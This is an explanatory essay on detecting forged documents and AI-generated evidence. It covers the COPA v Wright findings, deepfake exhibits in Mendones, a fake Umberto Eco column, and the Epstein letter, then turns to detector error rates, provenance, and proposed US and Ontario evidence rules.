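The High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA’s Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024), an appendix of 150 pages, goes through the documents one by one. Mellor found every allegation proved and held Wright responsible for each forgery. Most of the technical evidence came from Patrick Madden, a forensic examiner working for COPA, and Wright's own experts often agreed with him. The documents purported to show Wright developing Bitcoin before Satoshi published its design, the White Paper, in October 2008. In at least a dozen of the appendix's forty sections, a document contained something from after its claimed date. These are some examples:

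| Document | Claimed date | Later feature | Date of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissertation proposal | June to October 2007 | timestamp from Grammarly, a writing checker | August 2019 |
| Paper on competing transactions | June 2007 | the term "UTXO" | about 2012 |
| Computer code | October 2007 | a time library called "chrono" | proposed June 2008, released 2011 |
| Draft resembling the White Paper | 8 March 2008 | a version of OpenOffice | after 14 March 2008 |
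| Email to David Kleiman | 12 March 2008 | the sender's internet domain | January 2009 |

The OpenOffice draft has the smallest gap between its supposed date and its anachronism. Developers did not begin work on that version of the program until at least six days after Wright had supposedly used it. BAM could date the industrial production of a thread or pulp only to within a few years, but software can often be dated more precisely because developers number its versions and keep dated records of them.

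Somebody may have had a program before its release, as with Calibri in the Sharif case. Wright made this argument about the paper on competing transactions, which he had supposedly written three months before Microsoft released the version of Word used for it. He said he had received that version early through Microsoft's developer network. He gave no evidence, but the claim is not absurd, and the term "UTXO" was better evidence against the paper.

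For other documents, COPA ruled out early access by asking the people who had made the products. The designers of Calibri Light and Nirmala UI, two fonts in the dissertation proposal, gave evidence that the fonts had not yet been conceived at the proposal's claimed date. Hinnant, who developed the chrono library, said that in January 2008 neither the library nor its "sleep_for" function existed even on his own computer. Wright replied that he had built his own library from Project Chrono, a physics simulator. Hinnant said that the two had only a name in common and that writing a time library from scratch would have been quicker.

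Wright had a better general defence: old files can acquire new features, just as a book rebound after the war contains post-war thread. A file opened in newer software might contain traces of that software, and he blamed employees who had opened his files years later. Madden answered that somebody would have to change and save a file, not just open it, and the program would then record a new "last saved" date. The dissertation proposal had a trace from 2019 but a save date in 2007, which is much stronger evidence of backdating than the trace alone. The Grammarly timestamp was also only about two hours earlier than Wright's posting of the proposal online.

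### A notepad with an uncertain date

Wright relied on handwritten minutes, headed "Aug 07", of a meeting about plans for what became Bitcoin. The notepad they were written on was one of the least conclusive anachronisms. It matched a printer's proof from November 2009, and the manufacturer said that it had not shipped the pad until 2012. On the last day of the trial, however, Wright's barrister produced an archived web page that seemed to show the pad on sale in July 2009.

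No expert had analysed the page, and Mellor thought that at best it dated the pad to 2009, not 2007. But he thought Wright had probably picked up the pad at BDO, the accounting firm he left in December 2008, so he assumed in Wright's favour that the pad was available by then. On that assumption, Mellor wrote, it might have been unsafe to call the minutes a forgery on the pad evidence alone. He relied instead on Wright's other forgeries and on the contents of the minutes. They set October 2008, more than a year ahead, as the deadline for a document, and the White Paper appeared on the last day of that month.

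Sherliker, one of COPA's lawyers, writes in *A different way to defraud* that Wright's notepads did not exist until well after 2010. The judge was less definite about this notepad.

### Metadata and the edited drive

Some of Wright's forgeries were exposed without an anachronism. His accounting records listed Bitcoin transactions dated 2009 and 2010, but the software let users enter any date. The program's log showed that somebody had typed the entries on 6 and 7 March 2020. Wright said his solicitors had taken their screenshots before then, but the solicitors told the court that they had not received the login details until 9 March. Wright then forged an email during the trial to support his version.

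The log is metadata, which is information that a file or program stores about its own history. A font name or software version in the metadata can be an anachronism. A log entry from 2020 is simpler evidence because it directly records when somebody did something.

Metadata also exposed tampering with a computer drive that Wright presented as a time capsule from 31 October 2007. Sherliker describes the drive as the source of a second batch of evidence, which Wright put forward after Madden had discredited the first. COPA (2024) quotes Wright's argument that these documents, if authentic, would probably settle the question of his identity. More than 165,000 files on the drive, over 99% of the user documents, had the user identifier of the original computer. Seventy-one of the new documents had a different identifier, including every new document on the drive that supported his claim. Experts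 for both sides agreed that somebody had edited the drive between 17 and 19 September 2023, about two weeks after Wright received Madden's first report.

### Traces of AI generation

Madden also recovered deleted files from the drive. According to Sherliker, some still contained ChatGPT-style text beginning "Certainly, here's the code you requested". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a ChatGPT reply in a file from 2007 would also be an anachronism. Wright denied using ChatGPT and said that somebody had planted the deleted files, according to a passage of the findings that HackerNoon reprints. The main judgment notes, under the heading *Dr Wright's written evidence about the images*, that he did not give the other parties his ChatGPT data, although he had testified that he did.

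The phrase is good evidence that somebody used a chatbot for part of the second batch. That explanation cannot apply to the 2019 dissertation proposal or the 2020 accounting entries, which predate ChatGPT. The court did not need the phrase as evidence, because the edits to the drive were sufficient.

In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the evidence of AI was more important. The plaintiffs, who represented themselves, asked for summary judgment in March 2025. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected nine of their exhibits had been altered or generated by AI. The question was whether the people in the videos had ever spoken the words, rather than when the videos were made.

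The judge, quoted in Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, said the speakers were monotone, chose odd words and did not pause where one would expect. Their lips did not match the sound, according to Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*. EDRM also quotes her as saying that the picture looped, and that another exhibit seemed to show one of the speakers in a real interaction, which gave her something like a genuine sample for comparison. At a hearing in June, one of the plaintiffs said that some of the witnesses were dead or that she could not contact them.

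The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 Plus. eDiscovery Today (2025) quotes Judge Kolakowski, who pointed out that Apple's own AI features require an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max and a much later operating system. If the metadata was accurate, which she said she was only assuming, those features could not explain the speaker's odd appearance. But the mismatch does not identify the program that made the video.

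She dismissed the case on 9 September 2025 and barred the plaintiffs from bringing it again. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved the use of AI, and she refused in November, according to Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*. The objection has some merit, because she inferred the use of AI without identifying the tool. But a real witness does not repeat the same movements in a loop, and the plaintiffs could not produce some of the people who might have confirmed the testimony. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof*, citing NBC News, suggests that this may be one of the first documented cases of a party offering a deepfake as authentic evidence, though later deepfakes may be harder to detect than this clumsy one.

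### The false Umberto Eco column

Múlt-kor's *Az olasz értelmiség is bedőlt a mesterséges intelligencia Umberto Eco-cikkének* (2026) reports that Ciro Ascione, an Italian media researcher and former teacher, used ChatGPT to forge an image of a page from the magazine L'Espresso, dated 11 April 2010. The page carried a fake instalment of La Bustina di Minerva, a column Umberto Eco really wrote, under a title that translates as "The machine that will have read everything". The text imitated Eco's medieval references and irony, and it seemed to predict text generators and even model collapse, in which models get worse by learning from other models' output. The Nobel-winning physicist Giorgio Parisi and the philosopher Luciano Floridi were among those who shared it.

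A modern idea in a text from 2010 ought to arouse suspicion, but here it probably helped the forgery, because readers could take it for foresight, which they would expect from Eco. An anachronistic idea is much weaker evidence of forgery than an anachronistic font, since an imaginative writer may have an idea early.

Two Italian fact-checking sites, Open and BUTAC, found more definite mistakes. Using OpenAI's analysis tools, they identified meaningless generated graphics under the large initial letter. No generator could have drawn these in 2010, so they would be an anachronism if they were on the original page. But a defender could have said that somebody had used AI to clean up a scan of a real page. The other mistake cannot be explained this way, because the date was a Sunday and L'Espresso did not come out that day. Like the law in the Diaries that nobody ever issued, this is strong evidence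 of forgery but not an anachronism.

Ascione then admitted the hoax, so the use of AI is better established here than in the other cases. It is less clear whether AI was necessary. In *Falso d'autore*, an introduction to an interview with Ascione, Maiolica (2026) recalls inventing an endorsement by Eco during Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum, months after Eco's death. Many people on social media believed that too. In 2026, the generator contributed a whole column in a convincing style, laid out as a magazine page.

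### The letter in Jeffrey Epstein's name

On 23 December 2025 the Justice Department released a letter from its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The letter, written in Epstein's name to Larry Nassar, another convicted sex offender, referred to "our president". It briefly appeared to be one of the strongest links between Epstein and Donald Trump, according to Axios' *Epstein letter to Larry Nassar is fake, Justice Department says* (2025), but the department called it a fake within hours.

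WXYZ reproduces the department's first statement, which pointed to the envelope. It was postmarked in Virginia, although Epstein had been in jail in New York. The return address named the wrong jail and left out his inmate number, which outgoing mail requires. The envelope was processed three days after his death.

The postmark date attracts attention but is the weakest of the three details. A postmark shows when the postal service handled an envelope, not when somebody wrote the letter inside, and mail can take three days to process, so the date is not strictly an anachronism. The Virginia postmark and the address are harder to reconcile with a letter from a New York jail, and easy to explain if a stranger posted it elsewhere.

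The department added that the handwriting "does not appear to match" Epstein's, which is more cautious than "fake", the conclusion it attributed to the FBI. FOX 2 Detroit's *Epstein files* noted that the FBI itself had announced nothing by that night. Without a published examination, outsiders can assess the envelope but not the handwriting comparison.

The letter's custody record proves that it is older than today's AI generators, so no detector is needed to rule them out. The postal service returned the letter to the jail in 2019, staff there recorded its receipt, and, according to NOTUS, the jail alerted the FBI that year. The record begins only when the letter arrived at the jail, so it does not show who wrote it. The department did not name a forger, but it warned the public that its release of a document does not make the claims in it factual. The same caution applies to any archive,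 because official files can contain forgeries.

### Which tells were decisive

The four cases had different combinations of tells:

| Case | Anachronism | Trace of generation | Metadata | Missing or doubtful source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA v Wright | fonts, software, domains, terms | chatbot reply in deleted files | logs, save dates, user identifiers | no access to devices |
| Mendones | none reported | robotic speech, looping picture | phone too old for Apple's AI features | witnesses dead or unreachable |
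| Epstein letter | none in the strict sense | none reported | none (paper letter) | postmark and return address |
| Eco column | generated graphics, arguably | the same graphics | none reported | no issue on that date |

Anachronisms were decisive in one of the four cases, or two if the graphics on the Eco page are counted. Counting documents instead of cases would give a much higher share, because Wright alone submitted so many forgeries. Neither count can support a general rule, but the table suggests that anachronisms matter most when a forger claims an old date. Wright had to make files from 2019 or 2023 look like they came from 2007 or 2008, while the Mendones plaintiffs had no need to imitate an earlier period.

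Doubts about the source came up in every case, but they rarely prove forgery on their own, because witnesses sometimes die and people sometimes lose passwords. Wright refused to let COPA inspect the devices his documents came from. When COPA asked for the password to an encrypted file, he said he had lost his passwords in a hack in 2020, and then that hackers had attacked him at least ten times. Mellor did not have to decide how likely such losses are in general, because he already had the experts' findings.

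A better version of a document can also reveal signs of forgery that a copy hides. Wright relied on a blurred black-and-white picture of a flowchart, supposedly from June 2008. He had also disclosed a PDF of the same chart, with the same heading and the same time in the footer. The PDF contained fonts from 2015 or later and traces of an online flowchart service that did not exist in 2008. Converting the PDF to a picture had removed this evidence.

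### Why exposed forgeries cannot give a detection rate

All of these forgeries were detected. A forgery that a court accepted as genuine appears in its records as ordinary evidence, so no search of judgments will find it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent forgeries with obvious mistakes, which may make anachronisms look more common among forgeries than they are.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 of 1,000 forgeries contain an anachronism. Examiners catch 75% of these but only 10% of the rest:

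| | Forgeries | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| With an anachronism | 400 | 300 |
| Without one | 600 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 |

Anachronisms appear in 40% of all the forgeries but in 83% of the 360 that were exposed. If generators help forgers avoid anachronisms, so that only 100 of the next 1,000 forgeries contain one, examiners with the same detection rates would catch 75 of those and 90 of the other 900. The total would be 165, less than half the earlier number. A newspaper might report this as a decline in forgery, even though more forgeries would go undetected.

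Wright's deleted files show him removing anachronisms from his forgeries. One draft referred to a paper published in 2016, and he replaced the date with a question mark in the version he gave the court. Another draft called the White Paper "original", but the later version described a "proposed" system. The passage that HackerNoon reprints also describes changes of tense, because documents supposedly written before Bitcoin existed should not have discussed it in the past tense. Nearly all the documents in the second batch were in formats that store little or no metadata, unlike any in his original disclosure. Sherliker writes that the second batch lacked the signs of forgery found in the first.

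Madden could show these corrections because the earlier drafts were still recoverable. Without those drafts, he would still have had other evidence, including the user identifiers and records that only a later version of Windows creates. But a reader who saw only the corrected text would have found fewer anachronisms than Wright originally put in. Of the evidence in the four cases, this best supports the idea that exposed forgeries are unrepresentative of forgeries in general, although the court did catch Wright.

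The cases are also unrepresentative because so many people had a reason to look for forgery. COPA's legal team worked on Wright's claims for three years, and its witnesses included font designers and inventors of programming tools. Ascione's column circulated among well-known intellectuals and attracted professional fact-checkers. Few people would put the same effort into checking a false receipt for a repair bill. Such receipts could be detected much less often, and these four cases don't show how often.

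Companies that sell detection tools sometimes publish figures for document fraud, but they usually count the documents their software flagged, not confirmed forgeries. Many flagged documents can be genuine. GAPL, the most accurate specialised detector in the TextFake tests, flagged 76.2% of generated images and 17.5% of genuine ones. If a company ran it on 100,000 receipts, 1% of them generated, and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag 762 generated receipts and 17,325 genuine ones. Counting every flag as fraud would give a rate of about 18% instead of 1%.

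A commercial detector may make far fewer false alarms than that, but readers cannot tell unless the company publishes its error rates and checks a random sample of both flagged and unflagged documents. Even a real increase in flags might come from new customers in riskier businesses or from a more sensitive detector setting. The companies also benefit when the threat looks large, which does not make their figures wrong but is a good reason to ask how many flagged documents anyone has confirmed as forgeries.

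## Provenance and the rules for admitting disputed documents

When examiners find nothing wrong with a document, its history matters more. Stern and CBS knew very little about the history of their documents. Both turned to examiners to make up for this, but gave them too little material to judge whether the documents were authentic.

### Stern's secret source

Kujau posed as an antiques dealer and spent years selling supposed Hitler manuscripts and paintings to a businessman named Fritz Stiefel, who showed Heidemann one of the diaries. According to DW, the books had supposedly come from a Nazi plane that crashed in what later became East Germany. Heidemann visited the site and was convinced. The visit could confirm that a plane had crashed there, but it could not show whether the plane had carried diaries or who had kept them for the next thirty-five years.

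Stern told the Federal Archives even less. Walde and a colleague, Leo Pesch, came in April 1982 to ask for records about Hess's flight and mentioned a large collection of Nazi papers from private owners. Henke recalls that they showed him several sheets but gave no details of the collection's origin, size or contents, and did not mention diaries. The sheets lacked the context that lets an archivist check whether a letter fits the file it is supposed to come from. Office papers usually carry a file number or a stamp and lie among related papers.

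Stern had a practical reason for secrecy, which makes the gap in the diaries' provenance less suspicious but does not fill it. Bavaria's finance minister considered himself Hitler's legal heir and might have confiscated the papers. To prevent this, Stern agreed on 7 April 1983, fifteen days before the press release, to give the whole collection to the Federal Archives after publication. The Archives did not yet know that the collection included diaries.

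### Bill Burkett's two accounts

CBS got its copies of the Killian memos from Bill Burkett, a retired lieutenant colonel in the Texas Army National Guard and a critic of Bush. He said they came from George Conn, another former Guard officer, and CBS broadcast the story without confirming this with Conn. When critics challenged the memos, Burkett admitted that he had misled the network. He said a woman calling herself Lucy Ramirez had arranged for somebody to hand him the papers at a livestock show in Houston, and that he had copied them and burned the ones he received. Nobody has found Ramirez. On 20 September 2004 CBS announced that it could not prove the memos authentic and should not have used them.

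The change of story does not prove forgery, because a source may lie to protect a person who leaked genuine papers. But it removed the only link CBS thought it had in the chain of custody. Even if the first account had been true, CBS would still have needed to know how Conn got a dead officer's private file. Under the second account, nobody could ever test the sheets Burkett had copied.

### The CBS panel's advice

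*Background on Document Authentication* advises news organisations to keep looking for witnesses and a chain of custody after they hire examiners. If type matters, at least one examiner should specialise in it. Lawyers and government laboratories can recommend examiners. The organisation should interview the candidates, check their references and find out whether independent experts reviewed their publications. It should also be careful about what it asks the examiners, as the confusion over Matley's opinion showed.

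When the examiners have finished their separate, "blind" analyses, the client should compare both their conclusions and how certain they are. If one examiner calls a document probably authentic and another is certain, the client should find out why the first is less sure. It is also a warning if an examiner thinks there is too little information to decide. The client may then bring the examiners together to discuss their differences and seek a consensus.

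That meeting is the weakest part of the advice. When examiners work separately, their agreement is good evidence, but an examiner who changes his mind in a discussion may just be deferring to a more confident colleague. It would be safer to record each examiner's first opinion and give weight to a change only when he can point to a feature he had missed.

CBS had some of these warnings. Matley told the panel that the copies were too poor for him to judge the alignment of the type. Linda James, another of the network's examiners, had given its staff a list explaining the standard degrees of certainty. She and Emily Will regarded Tytell as an expert on typewriter typefaces, but he first spoke to CBS the day after the broadcast.

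### How a US court admits a document

American federal courts set a low bar for letting a jury see a disputed document. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party claims. The judge has to decide only whether a reasonable jury could believe the claim, and does not have to believe it personally. Thomson Reuters gives the example of a voice recording, which a party can support by calling a witness who knows the speaker's voice. The other side can still argue to the jury that the item is fake.

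Under Rule 1003, a copy is as admissible as the original unless somebody raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair. In practice, the court therefore relies heavily on the opposing party to notice a forgery and have the money and expertise to challenge it.

### Ancient documents

Often nobody is left who saw an old document being written. Rule 901(b)(8) therefore allows a party to authenticate a document by showing that it is at least twenty years old, that its condition creates no suspicion about its authenticity, and that it was in a place where it would likely be if authentic. The traditional justification is that someone forging it twenty years ago would have had to anticipate the dispute.

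This reasoning does not apply to a new forgery with an old date, because the forger makes it after the dispute begins and knows what it needs to contain. Strictly, the rule does not cover such a document, since it is not twenty years old. But if the main evidence of its age is that it looks old and mentions nothing recent, a forgery that fits the period will meet the age requirement as easily as the condition requirement. As forgeries improve, finding nothing suspicious becomes weaker evidence of authenticity, so a court that relied mainly on appearance could have almost no evidence that the document is genuine.

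The requirement about place is harder for a forger to meet. An AI-generated letter dated 1972 may be convincing, but it will not have been in a filing cabinet since 1972. The Killian memos would probably have failed this requirement because nobody could connect them with Killian's files, as would the Hitler Diaries because Stern had bought them through a dealer.

A forger can plant a page in an archive. The National Archives in London concluded in the 2000s that 29 papers about the Second World War in its files were forgeries that somebody had planted. An archive can rule out planting for a disputed page if it listed or photographed every sheet on arrival, but a record of the file's title alone is not enough.

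Even an authentic document may be hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. If Killian wrote that Staudt was putting pressure on him, the memo would be hearsay if a party offered it to prove that Staudt did so. Courts normally exclude hearsay, but Rule 803(16) makes an exception for ancient documents. Until 2017 the exception covered any document at least twenty years old, the same age used in the authentication rule.

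By then the emails and web pages of the late 1990s were about to reach that age. The judicial committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules feared that courts would have to admit masses of unreliable electronic records as proof of their contents. It first proposed abolishing the exception. Many lawyers objected because cases about pollution and diseases that take decades to appear often depend on old papers. The committee chose a cutoff date instead. Since 1 December 2017 the exception has covered only documents prepared before 1 January 1998.

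The authentication rule, Rule 901(b)(8), still uses a moving 20-year period. A document from 2006 is therefore old enough in December 2026, but its contents need some exception to the hearsay rule other than the one for ancient documents. The committee added a fixed cutoff to that exception because it was worried about genuine records with unreliable contents, not about forgeries, but the cutoff makes an earlier false date more useful to a forger. A forged letter could be admitted under the exception as proof of its contents if it were dated 1997, but not if it were dated 1999. This would be true even of a recent scan, because under the committee's explanatory note a scan takes the date of the original page.

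### Proposed Rule 707

Two proposals would change the federal rules of evidence to deal with AI, but neither is in force. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) distinguishes proposed Rule 707, which covers material that a party acknowledges is AI output, from draft Rule 901(c), which covers fabrications presented as genuine.

Proposed Rule 707 would still matter in a dispute over a forgery, because one side might offer a detector's result as evidence. An expert who relies on a detector already has to show that the method is reliable. A party might avoid that requirement by submitting a printout of the result or calling the person who ran the detector as a witness. The rule would prevent this by applying the requirements for expert testimony to the output itself.

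The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. A few commenters thought there was no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued, contrary to the rule's supporters, that it would let in more unreliable testimony. A separate rule for AI output presented without an expert could look like permission to leave the expert out.

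The revised draft partly meets that objection. It would require an expert except in exceptional circumstances, when it would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests. On 7 May 2026 the committee put off publishing this version until it had consulted technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form.

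The draft's explanatory note tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. This is the right question for detectors, because one kind of ordinary damage made DFFreq's flags almost worthless in the TextFake tests. A judge who looked only at a detector's results on clean images would greatly overestimate the value of a flag on a photocopied letter.

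### Draft Rule 901(c)

The draft rule on fabrications has two steps. A challenger who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the challenger does this, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that an item is authentic but accepts that a reasonable jury could put the chance above 50%. The judge would admit the item under the present rule, but would exclude it under the draft once the challenger had completed the first step.

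Supporters of the higher standard have a good argument. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) reports that even computer scientists now find it nearly impossible to tell some fakes from authentic content. A witness who sincerely vouches for a recording may therefore be wrong, and under the draft such testimony would not ordinarily be enough. Changing the rules also takes years, so waiting for a wave of cases could leave courts unprepared.

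Opponents reply that the expected wave of deepfakes has not come. Starling Lab (2026) reports an argument that a stricter standard for admitting evidence is premature because it is unclear what the change would stop. Judges could instead insist that a witness to an event was actually there, and lawyers can already attack an item's provenance and chain of custody. The committee's survey supports waiting. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, of the 931 federal judges who answered in January 2026, fifteen had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

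The survey's 1.6% figure could include only fakes that somebody had challenged, and the survey did not cover letters or memos. Brinsa also describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that helped produce an indictment. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, so the case is better evidence that courts can miss forgeries than that they need a rule about AI.

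In September 2026 Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, suggested eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge, including odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. As Brinsa points out, at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item. An official title used too early would presumably count as contradictory evidence.

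An anachronism may prove that a letter is forged without showing how it was made. The draft rule would raise the standard only if the challenger could also point to the use of generative AI. Kujau's handwritten diaries and a memo typed in Word would still face only the ordinary low threshold, though a forgery made by hand is just as harmful. The committee defends this limit on the grounds that AI has made forgery possible for anyone, and it has asked for advice on whether to cover other kinds of AI. A better rule might apply whenever there is substantial evidence of fabrication, whatever tool the forger used.

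The committee concluded in May that no amendment was needed for now, but that it would keep a text ready. It heard from a panel of technical experts in Boston on 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports disagreement over how to define AI and over the burden on litigators, and describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Ontario's presumption against undisclosed AI

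Ontario is taking a stricter approach in its civil courts. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules under which a court would presume material inadmissible if it found that AI had generated the material and nobody had disclosed this. If a party did disclose it, the court could ask for the system's name, its training data and evidence of its reliability. The rules committee has sent an amended draft to the province's attorney general, and its chair expected revised text in November 2026.

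The presumption gives litigants a strong reason to disclose their use of AI, but it does not help a judge with the difficult part, which is finding out whether an undisclosed document is AI-generated. It could also affect genuine papers. If somebody sharpened a scan of a real 1934 letter with AI without disclosing it, a court would have to decide whether the scan counted as AI-generated material. It would be sensible to compare the scan with the original letter, if that still exists.

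On 20 October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published non-binding checklists to help judges across Canada evaluate suspected AI evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*).

### Signed metadata and watermarks

At the Boston meeting, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, doubted that there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images, though the detectors described earlier catch some fakes today. Anderson also works on an alternative to detection, labeling files when they are created.

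The main standard for provenance labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021. When a camera or program saves a picture, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the picture. It adds details such as the device and the editing history, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the picture and the record have not changed since the signing. A certificate links the key to a company or person.

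A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that it has not been changed since. It does not show that the subject of a picture is genuine, because a photograph of a forged letter can also carry a valid signature. A missing signature means little, because most files have never had one and an ordinary screenshot does not preserve it.

An AI watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into an image's pixels or a text's choice of words. Detecting it with the developer's software is good evidence that the developer's model produced at least part of the file, but a file in which the software finds nothing could still come from another company's generator or from one that adds no watermark. Anderson told the committee that there is no universal check because each company runs its own system, and that these systems will never be completely reliable.

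Digital signatures cannot authenticate a sheet of paper dated 1972. Nobody signed files this way then, so a genuine memo would have no digital signature, and the lack of one is not evidence of forgery. An archive could photograph the memo today and digitally sign the photograph, but the signature would establish only that the photograph existed today.

Digital signatures could be more useful for documents created from now on. A signature with a trustworthy timestamp sets a latest possible date for a file, whereas a typeface or a thread sets an earliest possible one. In 2050, a contract signed and timestamped in 2026 would be easy to distinguish from one a forger had just backdated.

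### Genuine documents dismissed as fakes

People who know that AI can fabricate evidence may also stop believing genuine evidence, and someone with something to hide can exploit their doubt. Legal writers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* (Heaton, Cleary and Navin, 2026) warns that confidence in the courts suffers both when fabricated evidence is accepted and when judges wrongly dismiss real evidence as AI-generated.

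Experiments suggest that such false claims can work. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The denial increased support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective when they had seen a video. A disputed memo is more like the written reports than the video. However, the participants read news stories, not documents that an examiner could check. The experiments also predate today's video generators, so the difference between text and video may have narrowed since.

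People also reject genuine material without encouragement, as they did in the tests with receipts and Victorian prose. Courts have begun to require more than a general suspicion. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an American appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. In 2021, a New York judge set aside a verdict after a defence lawyer called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any basis. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) cites an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

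The first step of draft Rule 901(c) would apply the same principle, since a bare accusation would not be enough to start an inquiry. The second step could make genuine old papers difficult to admit. Many have passed through attics, house clearances and dealers, and their owners may have only a relative's word to support them. If a challenger shows that a detector flagged a real letter from 1972 and points to a gap in its chain of custody, the owner might fail to show that the letter is more likely than not authentic.
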